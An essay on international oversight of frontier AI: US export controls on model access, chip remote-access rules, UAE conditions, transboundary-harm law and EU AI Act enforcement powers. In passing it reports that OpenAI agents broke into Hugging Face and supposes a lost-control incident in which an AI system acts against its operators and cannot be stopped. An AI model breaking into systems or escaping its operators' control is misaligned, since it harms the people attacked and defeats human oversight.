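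One letter to one company cut off users in every country from two frontier models, without anyone having to find the data centres that ran them. No host state could have done the same. Anyone who worries about a model that starts doing serious damage will want some government to have this power.

The episode is less reassuring about how a government would use this power. The department meant to cut off foreigners but cut off Americans too. Customers abroad lost a service, and their governments had no say. When access returned, the first organisations Anthropic mentioned were American, although a British hospital network needs to find its software flaws as much as an American one does.

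### Why treating access as an export was new

The department cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also allow it to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Export lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter.

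Export controls normally apply when a foreigner receives something, such as a chip, a file of source code or a technical drawing. A customer who asks Mythos 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

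Mayer Brown found two other new features in the letter. It covered the model itself, whereas the 2025 framework had covered weights. The department also applied the power over military intelligence, which concerns particular countries, to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it went beyond what Congress had authorised.

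The firm still thought the security concern had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. It also suggested a narrower reading, in which the department was reacting to those abilities rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. On the broad reading, almost any American company with foreign users of its AI products might need licences.

### Britain's access to new models

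Britain has no major AI developer, but its AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind. Under voluntary agreements, developers let the institute test models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

The request became public two days after Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico reported that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before sharing them with partners, Bloomberg reported in Business Standard, and a British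 official confirmed this.

The American argument that the home state should examine a model first has some force. A model that can break into computers is itself sensitive, and each extra organisation with early access is another place from which it could leak. But the companies had already put these models on the market. The institute could presumably use them as any customer could, while the deeper access that testers need, for example to a version without safeguards, depended on Washington. A delay that lasts past the release also removes the main benefit of a second opinion, which is finding faults before the public uses the model.

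The institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's government played down the problem, but added of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The European Union also had to negotiate for access to Mythos.

The position eased in October, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with the US government, The Indian Express reported. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is hard to tell how complete the reversal was. Narayan said he was confident of continued access, but that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute has expertise that most governments lack, yet a change of attitude in Washington over a few weeks put its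 access in doubt.

### The November rule on rented computing

The broadest American claim so far concerns data centres. In the early 2020s the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent time on the same chips elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

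The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this route. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

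The threshold is low. It equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, the United States had approved G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 newer chips each. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one.

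The rule still applies after the sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer within Malaysia. The operator then needs an American licence, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt from this part of the rule.

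To enforce it, the bureau relies on the companies to check one another. A chip exporter must find out whether the data centre knows who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes the exporter knows of a violation. Exporters must also consider the customers' own customers, since a Singaporean firm might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. Systems that only rank or suggest products and content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

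Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The bureau now also requires a licence for almost any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips. If the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, the supplier sends monthly reports instead.

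The bureau calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its concern is that foreign companies could use American computing power to train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, or that assist cyber-espionage and disinformation. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

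The November rule helps oversight mainly because it gives every large operator with American chips a commercial reason to find out who is using them. It might also push host countries to do more themselves, since the bureau threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Shortly before the bureau published the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, although he may have had other reasons.

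The legal basis is less secure. The bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's statements about past deals contestable. The bureau now maintains that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence if a restricted company would use most of a data centre's capacity, and it invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves.

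A bigger weakness for safety is that the rule screens customers by nationality. A Chinese university spin-off with a harmless medical model might need a licence, while an American company could train a much more dangerous model in Malaysia without one. The bureau could write conditions about the work itself. The conditions it published in January for certain chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) include a laboratory check of every shipment and screening of remote users. They also cap the sales at half the volume sold to American customers, which protects those customers' supply.

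### What Washington asked of Abu Dhabi

The United States has attached conditions to the Abu Dhabi campus from the start. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the Stargate venture's American data centres in return for advanced chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), describes the investment promise as a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

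The July 2026 US rule that moved the UAE into the group of closest export partners still requires a licence for advanced chips, with exceptions listed in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can receive chips without a licence. So can G42 and its cloud division Core42, but only until April 2027. To renew their access without becoming US companies, they must apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the applicants' compliance record.

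The US government said it treated the UAE favourably because of the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. The United States keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that compliance in the UAE "may seem more legible to Washington" than in Saudi Arabia, where Humain holds a licence that the United States can revoke.

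Cutting ties with China and posting an officer fit the stated purpose, but matching investment does not obviously make anyone safer. EnterpriseAM collected several possible explanations from export-control experts for the condition that G42 become American. It could give Washington a way out if problems arise, such as technology reaching China, or something to trade in wider economic talks. It could also reflect the administration's interest in taking stakes in important companies, after its deals with Intel and US Steel.

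An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. This remains an allegation, but a foreign government that depends on American licences has reason to wonder how the United States decides who gets them.

The UAE has some leverage in this bargain, because its funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42's American shareholders want chip shipments to continue. But the two sides are bargaining over investment, China and the military relationship. None of the conditions above deals with how a model behaves or would require anyone to tell Oman or Qatar about an accident.

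### The threatened tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. Democrats had just won control of Congress after a campaign in which data centres were a potent issue, and Trump urged American communities to welcome data centres and demand money from the developers.

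The announcement did not change any law. Only Congress can create a federal tax, although it can delegate some powers to the president, and Trump did not name a statute. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that a tariff would not apply either, because a data centre in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2026 that the president could not use his main emergency economic powers to impose tariffs.

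If a later measure moved the data centres to the United States, it would become the host state as well. Supervision would be simpler because one government could both inspect the buildings and question the developer. Other countries would still use the models and could suffer harm from them, but would lose whatever influence they have as hosts.

### Whose safety the home state protects

American officials answer to American voters. A competent US government would still want to stop a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, because it threatens Americans too. It has less reason to act when the harm falls mostly abroad, as when an agent disrupts African banks or a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language few Americans speak. A home state that acted against a profitable company in such a case would bear the cost, while foreigners would get most of the benefit.

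American AI controls would also be hard to reconcile with the nuclear convention's rule that keeps regulators separate from promoters. The department that decides who may have the chips also committed the United States, in its press release for the November rule, to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. It also exempted American companies from the new licences for five countries. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, though it may be reasonable on security grounds, since an American parent company is easier to police.

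A state can weaken this power by using it. Each sudden shutdown or late change in licence terms gives foreign customers another reason to look for a different supplier, as India did at Tarapur. They have few good alternatives for training frontier models now, but a government planning a data centre for the 2030s might not want to assume that this will last.

### Models outside the home state's reach

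The June order worked because Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as services and kept the weights private. If a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and an order to the developer can stop it from distributing more but can't recall those copies. Nor can an order recall weights stolen from a private model. Even the ambitious 2025 framework covered only closed models. The home state therefore has much more power before publication, when it can require tests or forbid release, than it has afterwards.

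The US Commerce Department could not have sent an equally effective letter to a developer in Hangzhou or Paris, whose home state is China or France. The United States can restrict the chips that foreign developers buy or rent, but it cannot make their engineers hand over test results.

Anyone who defends American oversight on the principle that the home state should have final authority because it has legal power over the engineers must also accept China's final authority over Chinese models that run in Brazilian hospitals. Brazil would have no reason to accept home-state oversight permanently if the case for it rested instead on trust in a particular government or on where the best models are currently developed.

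In the hypothetical case of the Brazilian hospital, the developer's home state, France, is best placed to have the agent withdrawn everywhere and could do so within hours. But nothing in an export licence or a home state's own law would require it to respond to a request from Brazil.

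## The case for states exposed to harm

Brazil's claim in the hospital case rests on exposure, since the agent harms Brazilian patients and Brazil had no part in creating it. Advocates of rights for affected states argue that anyone who bears a risk deserves a say in it. Foreigners share the risk but not the jobs or tax revenue, and they cannot vote out the government that allowed the risk.

A right to compensation is not enough, because money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. The International Law Commission (2001), a group of lawyers that drafts rules for the United Nations, gave this as a reason to put prevention first. It also argued for listening to the countries at risk because they may know better than anyone which features of an activity would hurt them most. For example, Brazil's health ministry can find out which of its hospitals run on old software, while an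 official in Abu Dhabi or Paris would have no reason to ask.

### From smelter smoke to the climate

The legal duty behind this claim grew out of a dispute about air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They ordered the smelter to stop causing damage. But Canada had already accepted responsibility, as McIntyre (2020) notes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, so the arbitrators had little need to decide how careful a government must be.

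In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court ruled that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

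The victims had no say beforehand in either case. Argentina claimed the right to a say after Uruguay gave initial environmental approval, in 2003 and 2005, to two pulp mills on the river between them. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to first inform a joint river commission, which would check whether the plans might cause significant damage to Argentina. Uruguay did not send the information, although the commission asked for it several times, and gave Argentina the environmental impact assessments only after approving the mills.

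In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It held that Uruguay had no right to build during the negotiations but was free to build once they had failed. The court also found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not broken its duty to protect the river, since there was no conclusive evidence that the one mill in operation had harmed it. The court refused Argentina's request to have that mill dismantled and awarded no compensation, treating its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy.

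The court's most important holding for other disputes is that general international law, and not just the river treaty, requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned activity may cause transboundary harm. But each state decides what its assessment must contain, so a neighbour entitled to an assessment has little control over its quality.

In July 2025 the court applied the duty to greenhouse gases, which come from many sources and mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a flood to a particular power station. In a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the court confirmed that states must act to prevent significant harm to the climate. UNRIC's *Climate*, a United Nations summary, points out that this duty comes partly from customary law. Customary law grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even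 states that have signed no treaty on the subject.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the International Court of Justice also held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. In principle, then, a state can object to a breach without proving that it suffered more than others. The opinion covers both governments' own conduct and their failures to control private companies. But the court declined to decide how much of the harm each state had caused, because that would need a separate inquiry in each case.

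### What the 2001 articles require

In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted 19 articles on prevention, which turned the general duty to prevent cross-border harm into a procedure. It had taken up the wider subject in 1978, after deciding that lawful but dangerous activities needed their own rules. The General Assembly took note of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Indian lawyer who steered the final drafts. The UN page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles are therefore not binding by themselves, although parts of them restate customary law.

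The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the full text. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and the risk can be either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. The two states need not share a border. Most duties fall on the state that has the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, which for a data centre is normally the host state. The procedure runs as follows:

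1. Authorisation: nobody may start the activity, or make a major change to it, without the host's permission. The host must also review activities that were already running when it accepted the articles. If an operator breaks its conditions, the host must act, if necessary by withdrawing permission.
2. Risk assessment: the host bases its decision on a study of the possible harm abroad. The operator usually carries out the study, but the host has to evaluate it and take responsibility for the conclusions.
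3. Notification: if the study shows a risk, the host sends it to the states likely to be affected, along with the technical information behind it. They have up to six months to reply, and the host may not decide while it is waiting.
4. Consultation: any of the states can ask for talks about preventive measures. They agree on a timetable at the start and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly.
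5. Decision: if the talks fail, the host may authorise the activity anyway, but it must take the other states' interests into account.
6. Exchange of information: while the activity continues, and afterwards if it leaves a danger behind, the states share whatever would help to prevent harm.

In the consultations, the states weigh the risk and the means of reducing it against the benefits to the host state. They also consider whether the activity could take place elsewhere, whether the affected state would help pay for precautions, and what standards that state applies at home. The last factor could embarrass a government that demanded strict rules for foreign AI companies but did not apply them to its own.

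A state that receives no notification can start the process itself by sending the host a documented explanation of its concerns, which the International Law Commission intended to rest on more than a vague fear. The host must then either notify it properly or explain in writing why notification is not required. If the explanation does not satisfy the other state, the two hold talks. During the talks, the host should reduce the risk on request and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period, which is the closest the articles come to giving the other state a veto.

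The host must prepare contingency plans for emergencies, with the affected states where appropriate. If an emergency occurs, it must notify those states without delay, by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant information.

The exception for secrets could make much of this meaningless for AI. A host may withhold information that is vital to its national security, would reveal industrial secrets or concerns intellectual property. The Commission meant the exception to be narrow, and expected the host to describe at least in general terms the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. But a developer can call almost everything about a frontier model a trade secret, and a government can treat the model's hacking abilities as a security matter, as the US government did with Mythos 5. An affected state might be warned that a new model could attack computer networks, but receive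 no details that its experts could check.

If the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, any of them can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. The states must consider its report in good faith but need not follow it. Pemmaraju writes that many members of the International Law Commission opposed any compulsory way of settling disputes.

### Why consultation does not include a veto

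The articles' reasoning on vetoes comes largely from a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees. France planned to dam the lake and send its water down a different valley to generate electricity. The lake normally fed the river Carol, which supplied water to about 18,000 Spanish farmers. France promised to return the same amount of water through a tunnel before the river reached Spain, but Spain argued that the works needed its prior agreement.

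In *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), the tribunal reasoned that if France needed Spain's agreement, as Spain argued, Spain could stop France from acting on its own territory by objecting, however arbitrarily. The tribunal would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence, which it did not find in the treaties between the two countries or in customary law. The International Law Commission added that if a host state could not proceed when talks failed, an affected state could block any project by negotiating in bad faith.

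France still had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, even those not protected by a legal right, and satisfy them as far as it could while pursuing its own. It could have faced sanctions for breaking off the talks without good reason or delaying them abnormally. The tribunal also held that an affected state is the sole judge of its own interests, so France could not avoid notifying Spain by declaring the works harmless.

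The tribunal did not have to decide whether France could have gone ahead with a plan that seriously harmed Spain, because France was returning all the water. A state without a veto over a project can still have a right not to suffer damage from it.

In the Lake Lanoux arbitration, Spain feared that France's planned works would one day allow France to cut off Spain's water. The tribunal replied that the law does not presume bad faith, and that no rule stops a state from putting itself in a position to injure its neighbour seriously if it later breaks its promises. It added that technology had given states many instruments they could misuse, and that states had not needed permission to have them from the countries they might threaten. The ruling therefore does not support a government that objects to a foreign AI model because its owner could turn it into a weapon.

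The case against a veto is persuasive when the harm is modest and money can repair it, as when France could have paid farmers for lost water. It is less persuasive when the possible harm is permanent and enormous, because a host that is free to go ahead can risk lives abroad. But even then a veto would be open to abuse, since a government with a struggling AI industry could use it to hold back a competitor and cite safety as the reason. Consultation avoids that problem but leaves the decision with the state that profits. The experience of countries near nuclear plants gives some idea of how serious that drawback is.

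### Whether harm from AI is physical

The 2001 articles apply well to a data centre's direct effects on its surroundings. If a data centre near a border drained a shared aquifer, or its generators polluted the air in the next country, the neighbouring state could expect notification and talks, provided the harm was significant. The articles are harder to apply to harm caused by software.

The Commission required physical consequences because it wanted to exclude harm caused by governments' monetary and social policies. It explained that the harm must follow from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law", without an intervening policy decision. In its example of a weapons store, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion, but not the possibility that a government uses the weapons in a war.

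Suppose a criminal uses a model running in Abu Dhabi to break into the Brazilian hospital's network, and patients die because equipment stops working. The deaths are physical harm, but a person chose to attack, so the case resembles firing the weapons more than an accident in the store. Brazil's lawyers could reply that the Commission was thinking of decisions by governments, and that a host should foresee crime just as it foresees storms.

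A lost-control incident, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is closer to the exploding store because no human decides to cause the harm. Brazil would have a better argument in such a case, but it would still have to show that the system's actions count as a response to a natural law, which is an odd way to describe software that plans and adapts.

Purely economic damage probably falls outside the articles. If AI trading agents set off a bank run in Kenya, or a foreign service put call centres in the Philippines out of business, people could suffer badly without anything physical crossing the border. Deleted data is a borderline case. A lawyer could call it damage to property, but it is unclear whether the Commission had in mind the kind of link that exists between a command and a missing file.

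On a strict reading, the articles could entitle a neighbouring state to consultation about a campus's cooling water but not about the models trained there. Governments could close this gap by agreement, since the Commission left them free to specify which activities to cover. The articles also do not change states' other duties, including the Corfu Channel rule, which does not require physical harm. Affected states have therefore tried to apply that rule to computers.

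### Due diligence in cyberspace

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts carried out with computers. Governments have disagreed ever since about whether international law also requires this.

In April 2022 the criminal group Conti began encrypting Costa Rican government data and demanding a ransom. The attack disrupted tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency in May. The following year, the Costa Rican government published a position paper with one of the widest readings of due diligence in cyberspace, which it treated as a binding duty. The government held that a state must take reasonable steps against operations from its territory that violate other states' rights, and must also try to prevent significant harm to those states,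 even when private groups are responsible.

In 2021, Britain supported the voluntary norm but concluded that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Israel had taken a similar position the year before.

On Costa Rica's view, once Brazil told the UAE that an agent in Abu Dhabi was attacking the Brazilian hospital, the UAE would be legally required to take reasonable steps to stop it. On Britain's view, Brazil could only ask for voluntary cooperation unless it could rely on some other rule. Britain's caution is understandable, since a binding duty would create a lot of work for a country with many servers. But Britain also depends on foreign AI models and may one day want to make the kind of demand that Costa Rica's reading supports.

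Even under the wide reading, the duty would often protect Brazil only after the attack had begun, because it depends on what the host knows or should know, and the host cannot see what the machines in a data centre are computing. Due diligence is also a vague standard. McIntyre finds few formal rulings against states for harming shared rivers, although the damage is usually obvious and the responsible state fairly easy to identify. Harm done by an AI agent would be less obvious, and the responsible state would be harder to identify.

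### The claim that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that nobody knows how large this risk is, and that most experts who warn of it do not consider it highly probable. They base their argument on the size of the possible harm and on general agreement that the risk is above zero.

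They combine the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, with the right to life in human rights law. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, so it would apply even to states that have not signed a treaty containing it. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. If the precautionary principle sets the standard of proof for threats to life, governments must regulate dangerous AI before anyone can prove the danger. They find that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, do not specifically address extinction.

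If Druzin and colleagues are right, an affected state could demand regulation as a matter of law instead of asking for it. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The right to life is also hard for foreigners to rely on, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a government's own territory or jurisdiction. A Kenyan, for example, would find it hard to invoke America's duties under such a treaty.

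The duty to prevent transboundary harm fits better here than the right to life, because it exists to protect people abroad. It also covers unlikely catastrophes. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles count a low probability of disaster as a risk, and the Commission accepted that states may have to take precautions before the science is certain. Combining this duty with the right to life would make a stronger case than relying on the right to life alone, but foreseeability, causation and attribution would still be difficult to establish.

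A host state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. The International Law Commission's test is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer would have noticed, so a government cannot excuse itself by having been optimistic or badly informed. The duty also continues after approval, because a safe activity can become dangerous, as when an earthquake weakens a reservoir. Similarly, researchers may discover a new ability in a model that is already on sale.

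Governments can hardly call AI-assisted hacking unforeseeable under this test after June 2026, when the United States cut off access to two models because of it. Human extinction is a harder case because well-informed observers disagree about whether it is a realistic danger. That disagreement might be enough to require a government to investigate, but it does not show that the government must ban or delay a particular model.

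Causation was fairly simple at Trail, where one smelter was upwind of the damaged farms. It can be harder to prove with AI, because an attacker can use several models and the records of what each model did may be on servers in the host state. If the harm came from a race in which many companies cut corners, it would be more like climate change, with many contributors and no obvious way to divide the blame. The 2025 opinion shows that states can have a duty in such cases, but it does not explain how a claimant could prove a state's share of the harm.

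A state is responsible for failing to exercise due diligence in supervising a private company, even though the law does not normally attribute the company's acts to the state, that is, treat them as the state's own. This matters for AI because most claims would concern the acts of private companies. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not taken enough care in regulating the industry.

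For AI, the harder question is which state failed in its duty. Where several states claim jurisdiction over an activity, the Commission gave priority to the state where it takes place, which suggests the host state. It also expected every state with jurisdiction to do its part, so the home state would also be responsible.

Developing countries had already objected to being held responsible for foreign companies' plants on their territory. They had in mind Bhopal, in India, where gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in 1984. India was the host, but the company understood the risks far better than Indian officials did. According to Pemmaraju, a 1989 draft would have made a host country accountable only if it knew of the danger or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the host knew or had the means of knowing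 unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the developing countries.

Under the final commentary, a host state's duty depends on what it knew or should have known. Rich states are expected to take more care than poor ones, but every government must show some vigilance. A developing country that rents space to an American AI developer would be in much the same position as India, so the developer's home state should carry most of the duty to prevent harm by the model. The articles allow this but do not clearly require it.

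Even with a sound legal claim, Brazil could not make the United States, France or the UAE appear before the World Court unless a particular treaty provided for it, because none of them accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. For now, the duty is mostly useful in diplomacy. Brazil can use it to argue that another government owes it an explanation, which makes it somewhat more embarrassing for that government to stay silent.

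### Whom to consult when every state is exposed

In its discussion of due diligence, the Commission quotes Lord Atkin's judgment in a 1932 British case about a woman who fell ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer. He defined a neighbour in law as anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Under this definition, the neighbours of the smelter at Trail were the farmers in one valley, but the neighbours of a frontier model sold around the world could include everyone.

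The 2001 articles allow for some uncertainty about which states are at risk. If a host cannot identify all the affected states beforehand, it must notify the others when it learns of them. The Commission assumed that most activities would concern only a few states, and suggested that information of interest to many could go through international organisations. Sharing information this widely is feasible because sending a report to 190 governments takes little more effort than sending it to two.

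Consultation is much harder to extend to every country. The six-month limit could run for all of them at once, so adding countries need not lengthen the wait, but six months is already a long time in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. Governments would also make different demands, such as stricter tests, cheaper access or no release at all, and a host could not strike a fair balance with each of them separately. A veto would be even less workable, since any one government could block a model that all the others wanted.

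A host could consult fewer states by distinguishing between kinds of exposure. If a developer plans to connect an agent to hospitals in Brazil and Egypt, those two countries have a stronger claim than Norway to be consulted about the connection. The distinction would not shorten the list for a catastrophe that could reach every country, because Norway's claim would then be as strong as Brazil's. Regional groups could choose representatives to examine the assessment and negotiate for their members, although small states might doubt that a larger one would press their concerns.

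The climate opinion helps exposed states less than it first appears to. If states owed a similar duty to the whole world over AI, any state could object when another broke it, but would not gain a right to join the talks before a model's release. Most governments would also need help to use such a right. A host state could satisfy the notification rule by sending them all the same technical file, but many ministries have no one who can evaluate a frontier model, and receiving the file would not make them any safer.

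## The case for states where the service is used

In the hospital case, the state of use is Egypt, where local businesses buy the agent. Egypt can set the terms on which anyone may sell to them, even though it has no servers to switch off and no engineers to question.

Governments have long applied their safety rules to goods sold in their territory, wherever the goods were made. If a country bans a toy because it catches fire too easily, the ban covers imported and domestic toys alike, and nobody has to inspect the foreign factory. A manufacturer that wants to sell there changes the toy. Similarly, a regulator can set conditions for an AI service, fine a company that breaks them and, as a last resort, order local network operators to block the service. Officials can do all of this within their own country, without another government's consent.

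The claim is also fairly modest. Egypt would not be telling Brazil or France how to regulate AI, and a developer that found Egypt's conditions too strict could sell elsewhere. The conditions would mostly affect people whose own government wrote them. They would apply equally to American, Chinese and French companies, whereas under home-state oversight each company is overseen by its own government.

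The more a company wants a state's customers, the more pressure that state can apply. The European Union (EU) has about 450 million inhabitants, so few companies would readily give up its market. It has also written the most ambitious law of this kind.

### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). It also applies to a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people there use the output of its AI system. For example, a recruitment agency in Dubai that uses AI to rank job applicants for a bank in Madrid has to comply.

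The rule about output would probably not help the victims of a cyberattack. If an agent running in Abu Dhabi broke into a hospital in Lyon, the hospital would suffer the effects, but nobody in France would be using the agent's output in any ordinary sense. The Act mainly protects Europeans when they use AI or when others use it to make decisions about them.

A foreign company might ignore letters from European regulators, so the European Union requires a model provider based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. It also answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is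 breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Providers of free, open-source models with public weights do not need a representative unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

### What the Commission can demand

The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It now has three main powers:

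1. Documents: under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance.
2. Evaluation: under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
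3. Measures: under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Although the articles use the word "requests", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the fine is based on worldwide turnover, a company cannot reduce it by keeping its European sales small.

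Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly set this condition for withdrawing a model, and requires only that the withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal, since it is more drastic.

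The AI Office used its power to demand documents for the first time on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

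On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

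The Commission would need people who can test a frontier model before it could justify a recall. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). WTOP News reported that the AI Office was getting another 38 people to monitor companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Outside experts could help, but the companies under investigation are competing for the same people.

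### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act a few days before enforcement started. Its best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems such as those used in recruitment now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028.

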